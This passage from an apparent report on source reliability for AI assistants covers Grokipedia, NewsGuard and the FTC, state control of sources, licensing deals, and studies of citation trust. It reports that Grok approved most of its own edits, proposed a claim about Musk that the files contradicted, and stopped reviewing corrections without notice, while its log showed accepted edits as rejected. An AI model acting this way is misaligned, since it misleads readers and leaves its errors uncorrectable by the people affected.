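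The bans also raised concerns about the Foundation's power. Serbian editors protested in an open letter, and some commenters on *The Signpost* objected that nobody could assess a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Others asked for patience, since the report on Croatian Wikipedia had appeared about seven months after Kubura's ban, though complaints about that edition had been public for years. A central body that can remove administrators may be the only way to free a captured edition, but it could also use that power to capture one, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening if the Foundation keeps its reasons private.

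### An encyclopedia with one owner

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, points out in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Wikipedia has no editorial team to fire, which makes it hard to capture by replacing its staff. She argues that Wikipedia's opponents have therefore turned to building rivals with their own rules. Elon Musk, who has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles written or adapted by xAI's language model, Grok.

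Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8% of these articles in the first few days and measured how similar their vectors were, passage by passage, to those of the Wikipedia articles of the same name. More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice saying xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these averaged a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical vectors. The rest averaged 0.77. Some passages were exact copies, including a sentence about an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical mistake. An assistant that used Grokipedia to check a claim from Wikipedia could be reading the same text twice.

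The two encyclopedias differed more in their sources:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times. The corresponding Wikipedia articles cited neither.

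These categories come from Wikipedia's own editors, so the comparison favours Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated it with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings. Domains scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Domains scoring 0.2 or less received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share of Wikipedia's. Triedman worked part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation, but he and Mantzarlis conducted the research independently of it.

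The number of articles with a blacklisted source partly reflects article length. Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, so each had more chances to include a blacklisted one. Grokipedia also used more academic sources, with 19 academic domains among its 100 most cited, compared with two on Wikipedia.

The Grokipedia articles that differed most from Wikipedia's included those on elected officials and controversial topics. Journalists who checked individual entries found slants that seemed to match Musk's political views. Many Grokipedia articles are close copies of Wikipedia's, so if xAI did slant its encyclopedia towards its owner's views, a random sample of articles could easily miss it.

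### Grok reviews its own edits

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok accepts or rejects them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis from Columbia University's journalism school, found that Grok had come to make more than three-quarters of all suggestions itself. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

Grok sometimes rejects its own proposals. For example, it rejected its suggestion to mention a US congresswoman's refusal of a television interview because it considered the episode a minor personal conflict. But a model that reviews its own work is a poor check on errors that come from its training or its sources, because it may make the same mistake twice. In January 2026 Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. Files released the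 day before had mentioned Musk several times, though a mention is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". An owner's control makes capture easy but does not prove that it has happened. CJR cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Musk had previously manipulated some of Grok's answers, but much of the process behind Grokipedia is invisible from outside, so it is unclear how far he influences individual articles.

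### Five months without corrections

In Grokipedia's first months, Grok typically decided on a suggested edit within about three minutes, far faster than Wikipedia's editors settle a dispute, but it later stopped making decisions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an uncontroversial fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other people had already suggested it, and all of these suggestions were still in the queue.

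The researchers then examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and none of those submitted later. Across the sample, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. To find out whether Grok was still making changes outside the queue, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text on any of them.

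In the sample, 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, so a flood of spam could not explain the halt. Before April, Grok had accepted about three-quarters of such updates. xAI did not announce the halt, and people kept submitting corrections that nobody was reviewing. Someone with a false statement in their Grokipedia biography had no way to get it removed.

The public log was unreliable too. Each suggestion was linked to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia in March seems to have broken many of these links. Suggestions that Grok had accepted then appeared in the log as rejected. This happened to nine of ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, even though the article apparently still contained the changes. The opponents of Croatian Wikipedia's administrators could at least use its page histories as evidence, but an outsider who relied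 on Grokipedia's log would have been wrong about which edits had been accepted.

Grokipedia's errors can also reach people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Ahrefs published these figures before Grokipedia stopped accepting corrections, so they do not measure how often AI systems cited outdated articles. But some assistants were already using Grokipedia as a source, and they had no warning that it no longer accepted corrections.

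### After the restart

Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September 2026, after a break of more than five months. Mantzarlis then checked its pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April, and eight still named the wrong head of government, according to *Briefing* (Silverman, 2026), from the news site Indicator. Grokipedia still listed Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had recorded the change the same day. Mantzarlis chose countries where an outdated page was likely to be wrong, so the result does not represent Grokipedia as a whole. It does show that accepting edits again did not clear the accumulated errors.

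Some pages were only partly up to date. The SpaceX article mentioned the June share sale near the top but further down still described it as a future event, so a RAG system could retrieve either version.

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, compared what Grokipedia and Wikipedia had written about him in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). One Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. A second was about the right man, but he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Grokipedia had labelled both articles "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's 700-word article on him had no errors.

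Adair nevertheless thought Wikipedia could learn from its rival. Wikipedia's article about him dwelt on trivial events in his career, gave too little attention to larger ones and included no criticism of his work. He had not tried to improve it because Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy bars people from editing their own biographies. Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the web, and Adair thinks it can add balance to articles that need it. He suggests that Wikipedia's overworked editors use these abilities. Since March 2026, the English edition has banned the use of AI to generate or rewrite article text, except for basic copyediting and translation, but editors could still use a model to find sources and then read them themselves.

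## How do governments and companies influence what counts as a reliable source?

Croatian Wikipedia's administrators and Grokipedia's owner controlled their encyclopedias from the inside. A government or company can also influence a source from outside, by driving away its customers, deciding which publishers anyone may use, or paying to appear in the answers. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, is central to the main American dispute about this. Its conservative critics fear that AI companies will treat its political judgments as facts, while NewsGuard accuses the US government of punishing it for those judgments.

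### How NewsGuard scores a news site

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its analysts judge each site on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects errors and discloses its owners. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, for a total of 100. Publishers can respond before a rating appears, and a written "Nutrition Label" explains the score. By February 2026 the company had rated 38,742 news sources, about a third of them websites.

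Advertisers buy NewsGuard's scores to keep their ads off unreliable sites. In February 2023, NewsGuard began offering the same data to AI companies in machine-readable form and suggested that they use it to train models to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* (June 2026) objected that a model trained this way would trust Chinese propaganda more than many American news outlets. The table shows some of the scores it reported. The last column leaves out the 22-point criterion for whether a site publishes so much false or egregiously misleading content that visitors risk being significantly misled.

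| Outlet | Score out of 100 | Points on the other eight criteria, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 | 58 |
| China Daily | 44.5 | 22.5 |
| One America News Network | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 | 20 |
| The Federalist | 17.5 | 17.5 |

China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party runs, scores more than twice as high as the conservative outlet Newsmax. A single pass-or-fail judgment accounts for 22 of the 24.5 points between them. On everything else, the two are only 2.5 points apart, and One America News scores the same as China Daily.

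Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, defended that judgment to the Washington Free Beacon. He said Newsmax had published enough false claims to fail and China Daily had not. He accused the reporter of cherry-picking, since Fox News, the *New York Post* and many other conservative outlets score well above China Daily.

NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski also conceded that China's control over information may mean that some false claims in China Daily can't be disproved. A government can therefore protect its newspaper's score by suppressing the evidence against it. Skibinski thinks guessing which claims are false would be far worse. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, would prefer NewsGuard not to rate Chinese outlets at all.

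The single score also doesn't show differences between subjects. NewsGuard warns in its label that China Daily "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy" and has denied evidence of abuses against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but a ranking formula that uses only the score of 44.5 would treat its articles on Xinjiang the same as its articles on any other subject.

### Is NewsGuard biased?

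The Washington Free Beacon found that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six donated to Republicans. It also cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. These findings are good reasons to want an outside check on the ratings, though neither proves bias, because people can set their politics aside at work and the outlets may differ in accuracy.

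In response to accusations of political bias, NewsGuard says it scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. It adds that within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of favoring them. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a rater is fair, since one of the complaints could be right.

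In a smaller dispute, the *Free Beacon* got NewsGuard to change the text of its label. The label had accused it of publishing a false claim about a partnership between a voter-registration group and Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software. After the paper produced two web pages that supported its article, Skibinski removed the accusation but did not accept that NewsGuard had made an error. The score stayed at 80 because the example had never affected it. A small site that doesn't know which AI systems use its score would find it harder to get such a change than a publisher with a newsroom.

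It is unclear how much AI companies use NewsGuard's scores. NewsGuard does not name its clients, and Anthropic and Microsoft told the Washington Free Beacon that they do not train their models on its data. Skibinski said that AI companies license only a product covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not the ratings of American news sites. If so, licensing has not led to the feared outcome, in which chatbots learn to distrust Newsmax because NewsGuard does. NewsGuard would still sell AI developers the full set of ratings if they wanted it.

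### What agreement between raters can show

Comparing ratings from different groups is one way to test whether they are arbitrary. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. It then estimated the missing scores and combined the sets into one list of 11,520 domains. Triedman and Mantzarlis's second comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia used scores of this kind.

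Such agreement is much easier to explain if the raters are responding to something real about the sites, such as how often they publish false claims, than if each rater is judging on a whim.

But a high correlation can hide disagreement about sites of similar quality. Suppose one rater gives four sites 90, 85, 15 and 10 points, and another gives the same sites 85, 90, 10 and 15. The correlation is 0.99 because both raters separate the two good sites from the two bad ones, yet they disagree about which good site is better and which bad site is worse. A system that only blocks the worst sites could use either set of ratings, but one that ranks reputable newspapers against each other would get different results depending on which set it used.

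As with fact-checkers, agreement among the raters can't reveal a bias they all share. Asking people with different politics is a better test for one. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans saw less difference than Democrats did between mainstream and hyperpartisan sites, mostly because they trusted mainstream sites less. The experts' broad division into better and worse sites is therefore not just the opinion of one political side. The result doesn't settle whether Newsmax deserves 20 points or the 42 it would have if it had passed the disputed criterion.

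Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low NewsGuard rating, sued the company for defamation in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025 because the ratings were protected editorial judgments. That is a sound legal position for a publisher, but a developer who weights search results by NewsGuard's scores is using an editorial judgment as a measurement.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

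In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. The order covered its methods, finances, customers' names and communications about its ratings. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations that received such demands. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising away from certain publishers. An advertising agency may decide on its own to avoid a website, but competitors may not agree to boycott it.

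This theory does not require NewsGuard's scores to be wrong. If all the large agencies follow one list, a publisher with an undeserved low score loses most of its advertising at once and has no other large agency to turn to. The agencies' errors are then correlated, and competition law is a reasonable way to prevent this.

NewsGuard argues that the investigation was retaliation for its ratings. It told the agency that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, too little to make it a plausible target. It also cited statements by Ferguson, who in November 2024, before he became chairman, had accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson replied that officials often announce their enforcement priorities, and that the other 16 demands showed the agency had not singled NewsGuard out.

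### When accuracy counts as a viewpoint

The FTC also acted on NewsGuard's customers. When the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC attached a condition to the deal. A draft from June 2025 barred the merged company from agreements that steered advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, the British channel GB News and a conservative association then commented that the draft might not achieve its aim. In the final version, from September, those viewpoints include views on "the veracity of news reporting", and another clause covers adherence to journalistic standards.

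The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the FTC, reports in *A First Amendment Win* that Newsmax had sent a 14-page comment demanding that the order cover NewsGuard. Ferguson answers that the order does not name NewsGuard and applies to any company offering similar services. Both can be true, because a rule written in general terms can still match what a publisher with a low NewsGuard score wanted.

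Omnicom can still avoid a publisher on these grounds if an advertiser expressly asks it to, as the FTC (2025) explained when it approved the order. The FTC reached similar settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in April 2026, and later with Havas. The order and these settlements together cover all of what the FTC calls the "Big Six" advertising agencies.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP, forbids WPP from agreeing with rival agencies to avoid a publisher, the conduct the FTC investigated. It also goes further, forbidding WPP from relying on ratings like NewsGuard's to place ads on its own initiative, even if no other agency does the same. WPP may use a list that an advertiser asks for, but it may not offer that list to a second client. WPP therefore can't buy one set of ratings and apply it to all its clients,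 which was presumably what made agencies attractive customers for NewsGuard.

This second paragraph is hard to justify solely as a remedy for collusion. It does prevent many agencies from ending up with the same list without colluding, which is the kind of monoculture Kleinberg and Raghavan described. But it applies only to lists based on politics, accuracy, journalistic standards or diversity, so every agency could still separately buy the same list of violent websites. It also treats a judgment that a report is false the same way as a judgment that its author is a socialist.

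The order lasts ten years, and WPP admitted no wrongdoing. A monitor whom WPP pays and the FTC must approve will check compliance for the first five years. Federal judges had to approve the settlements, but settling meant there was no trial, and the company that sold the ratings was not a party. The FTC's internal check on its own decisions had also weakened by the time of the Havas settlement. According to the FTC, one commissioner voted in favour and the only other was recused.

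### NewsGuard in court

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the demand and the merger condition violated its right to free speech. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC withdrew the demand in April, saying that its new settlements with advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse by keeping more agencies from buying its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because she found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Her ruling did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated.

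The FTC and NewsGuard disagree about how the investigation has harmed NewsGuard. In March, Ferguson observed that NewsGuard had not alleged any change in what it published. But NewsGuard's lawyer told Friedrich that the company had stopped publishing reports on misinformation in domestic advertising and now reported only on foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. The lawyer also put the cost of complying at more than 30% of NewsGuard's total revenue. NewsGuard's earlier petition had claimed only that legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

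A different judge had been more receptive in a similar case. Chen and Moore (2025) report in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* that Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, received a demand in the same investigation. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025 because she found that Media Matters was likely to prove retaliation, and the FTC appealed.

The D.C. Circuit heard NewsGuard's own appeal in October 2026. The judges pressed its lawyer on what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had appeared by early December.

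The FTC's orders apply only to buying advertising in the United States, so they don't stop AI companies from licensing NewsGuard's scores. Their effect on AI would be indirect. A rater that loses its largest customers has less money to keep tens of thousands of ratings up to date, and one that fears another investigation may avoid criticising domestic outlets. The rater would then be a less useful source, even though nobody had altered its scores.

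Government money can also influence a rater, because a rater that depends on official contracts has a reason to please whoever awards them. NewsGuard received a $750,000 Pentagon contract in 2021, and in 2023 it offered to help AI companies meet the commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Nobody has shown that NewsGuard changed its ratings to please the government, but this is the same kind of risk under a different administration.

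### China's approved sources

The Chinese government directly decides which news sources other websites may republish. In October 2021 its internet regulator published a list of 1,358 approved sources. The list left out Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigative reporting.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, state that their purpose is to promote the healthy development of generative AI and protect national security and the public interest. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on data from lawful sources. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

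Under a technical standard from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, developers must examine a sample of a source's text before using it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, they may not train on that source. Harmful content includes violent and pornographic material, as well as text that damages the country's image or undermines its political system. Developers are also expected to use several sources for each language and type of text. This brings in a variety of publishers, but the state still decides what any source may contain.

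Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so there is no independent check on the government's definition of harm, even though users can complain to the regulator about a service and companies can contest penalties. When Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention, none gave any information about him (*Controlling information in the age of AI*). NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

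A refusal shows users that something is missing, but a government's account is harder to notice when it appears without attribution. Such text can also reach models built elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that traced government-controlled Chinese content into the text used to train AI models. The researchers compared this to laundering, because the model repeats the content without its source. The study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models, but the content can reach them without deliberate manipulation. If a government controls most of what people publish in a language, a developer who collects text in that language will get a curated source without choosing one.

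### India's official fact-checker

India's government tried to give its own fact-checks legal force. Online platforms there are generally not liable for what their users post if they follow certain rules. In April 2023 the government added a rule requiring platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left such a post up risked losing its protection from liability. The government said the rule was meant to protect the public from misinformation about official matters.

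The comedian Kunal Kamra, who satirises politicians, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court along with groups representing journalists. The two judges hearing the case disagreed in January 2024. In March the government named the Press Information Bureau's fact-checkers as the official unit, and the Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. A third judge then sided with the challengers, and in September 2024 the High Court struck down the rule, holding that it violated the rights to free speech and equality and that the phrase "fake, false or misleading" was too vague.

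A government knows some things about its own business better than anyone else, such as whether a notice about a new tax is genuine, but it also has the strongest motive to call an embarrassing report false. The rule would have made it the judge of such reports about itself. The Press Information Bureau still publishes fact-checks, but a platform doesn't lose its legal protection for ignoring them.

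Despite the ruling, Indian authorities can still send platforms removal notices under another section of the same law, using a portal called Sahyog. X, Elon Musk's social network, challenged this system, and the Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. The next month, the government changed the rules so that only senior officials can issue these notices.

### Truth as a condition of sale

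The US government can influence AI models as a customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and not to favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor failed to comply, it can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

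The order doesn't require models to use particular sources, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. A vendor can also meet part of the requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model, and can dispute a cancelled contract in court. Despite these limits, a large customer's preferences could affect what the public gets, because companies rarely want to maintain two versions of a model.

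Problems arise when officials disagree with the evidence. The order requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model that followed this wording on the origin of COVID-19 would have to contradict the White House's page about a laboratory leak, and the agency deciding whether to keep the model works for the president.

### Official pressure on Wikipedia

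Wikipedia has no advertisers, and its host does not rely on government contracts, so officials have put pressure on its editors and its legal position instead. In August 2025, two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records on organised attempts to insert propaganda into articles. They said they were concerned that foreign governments, and academics at publicly funded institutions, were using Wikipedia to influence Americans. They asked for the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

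The concern is plausible, since groups of editors have coordinated to slant articles. But most of the evidence of such behaviour is already in public page histories, and knowing who an editor is does little to show whether an article is accurate, though it does make it possible to punish the editor. A letter from a committee chairman is not legally binding, so to force disclosure the House committee would have to issue a subpoena, which the Foundation could fight in court on free-speech grounds. Comer's committee had also begun investigating NewsGuard, which says in its complaint that the investigation did not proceed after the company presented its evidence.

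Courts have checked government pressure on reference sources, though sometimes slowly. Turkey blocked every edition of Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles that described links between the Turkish state and militant groups in Syria. The country's Constitutional Court ruled against the block in December 2019, more than two and a half years later.

In India, the news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation over a Wikipedia article reporting accusations that ANI had served as a propaganda tool for the government. In October 2024, the Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to take down a separate Wikipedia article about the lawsuit. The Supreme Court overturned that order in May 2025. With the page down for those seven months, an assistant restricted to Wikipedia could not have told anyone about the case.

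### Do publishers who sell their articles get cited more?

AI companies also decide which publishers to pay. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and many large publishers have since made similar deals with AI companies. Some cover training, and others let a chatbot display or summarise current articles. News Corp's deal with OpenAI in 2024 was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to its own newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*.

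Licensing deals with publishers can improve an AI assistant's answers by giving it legal access to professional reporting that would otherwise sit behind a paywall. They also create a conflict of interest, because a company that has paid for one newspaper's articles has a reason to use them even when another paper's coverage is better. In May 2024 the trade magazine *Adweek* reported on a sales document in which OpenAI offered members of a "preferred publisher" programme priority placement in its chatbot's answers, though the offer does not show that OpenAI built such a feature.

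The best-known test of citations found that a chatbot may fail to identify a publisher even when its developer has a deal with that publisher. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the newspaper's owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. The study did not test which outlets the tools choose when someone asks about the news.

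In early 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 questions about the news to four AI tools. ChatGPT cited *The Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, in more than half of its answers, and several other large British newspapers in fewer than 4% each. The deal may not explain this difference, because Google's Gemini, which the deal does not cover, also cited *The Guardian* more often than any other newspaper. *The Guardian* has no paywall, so any system can easily read its articles. Neither tool cited the BBC, which had blocked the programs they use to collect pages.

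So payment and citation sometimes go together, but this evidence doesn't show that one causes the other. To find out, researchers would have to measure how a chatbot's citations of a publisher changed after the publisher signed a deal, and compare that with the change for similar publishers that hadn't signed one. Even then, an increase might come from better access to the articles, not from a decision to favour them. The BBC's absence shows how much access matters. A publisher that refuses to let an AI company read its work can disappear from the answers, however reliable it is, and users can't tell from the remaining citations that a contract, a block or a paywall determined which ones appeared.

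## Do users check answers that cite a source they trust?

Readers can check whether an AI assistant reported a source correctly by opening the cited article. That takes time, and a familiar source name may make checking seem unnecessary. Psychologists were studying how much people rely on familiar names long before AI assistants existed.

### The source's name as a shortcut

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course short articles on four current controversies. Some booklets attributed an article to a trusted source, while others attributed the same article to a distrusted one. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*,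 which 1% considered trustworthy.

The researchers asked the students for their opinions five days before the reading and again straight after it. They took the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted the share in which a student moved away from it. The result was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Only 61 students attended every session, so the figures for single topics are unreliable. On submarines the result was 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but on the future of cinemas it was slightly higher for a gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine.

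The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly. The source's name mainly affected whether they accepted the article's conclusion. When Hovland and Weiss tested the students again four weeks later, the scepticism about distrusted sources had faded, because students tended to separate what they had read from its author. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Someone who doubts an AI answer because of its source may likewise come to believe it after forgetting the source.

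Later research confirms that the source affects how people judge a claim, though the effect is usually moderate. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which a credible source shifted attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations just after reading. The effect varied with how much people already knew and how strongly they held their views. Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman (2026), in *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, combined 18 experiments with 14,188 participants. Cues such as an expert author or a large number of likes raised the perceived credibility of posts by 0.31 standard deviations, so an average person who saw a cue would rate a post as more credible than about 62% of those who saw none. Authoritative sources had more effect than other sources. Students responded more strongly than other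 people, so Hovland and Weiss's students may not be typical.

Trusting a source because of its name saves effort and is often sensible. *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* gives the example of a senior professional's translation, which probably contains fewer mistakes than a student's. The experiments on source preference showed that language models use names in a similar way. The shortcut fails for both people and models when a reputable source is wrong.

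### Do citations make people trust an answer?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions, on any subject they chose, and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

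The researchers took some of the citations at random from other people's questions, so these had nothing to do with the answer. After adjusting for the participants' demographics, they estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point increase that remained could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treated the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

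A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults nine answers that Google's AI had written on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Adding links to the same text raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

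Li and Aral then replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw none, but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. The other links still worked and the text did not change, so many participants may never have come across the problem. Even before the links were replaced, Google's answer on how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation.

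In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong version of the medical answer gave the starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Across the three subjects, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones 3.63. Icons showing that the chatbot had sources made little difference to these ratings. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the icons no longer affected trust.

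These three experiments suggest that a citation slightly raises trust, whether or not it supports the answer. A link to a respected encyclopedia might raise trust more, as the older research on names would predict, but none of the experiments compared famous sources with obscure ones.

### How often people follow the links

In surveys, most people say they check. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, about 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was looking for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

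Browsing records show far less checking of citations. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the participants' 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

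| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after the researchers allowed for each person's habits and for the length and form of the query. But they had to reconstruct the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different Overview, and they recorded at most three cited sources for each. A low click rate also does not prove carelessness. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes may have no reason to check, and most visits to pages without an Overview did not lead to a click on a result either.

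Google shows Overviews for some kinds of question more than others, so these records cannot prove that the Overviews caused the difference. A newer randomised field experiment provides better evidence. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Overviews in that experiment reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users were no more satisfied. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, caution that the experiment's 1,000 participants had opted in and were relatively active and knowledgeable users.

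Checking was more common in experiments that asked people to evaluate the answers. Ding and colleagues measured checking only by whether participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Participants did this for about 10% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of the people who saw citations did it at least once. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students still clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of the nine. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate.

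Users may not check sources partly because checking takes effort. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom said that she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. Another took the link as a sign that research had been done: "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

### What happens when people look

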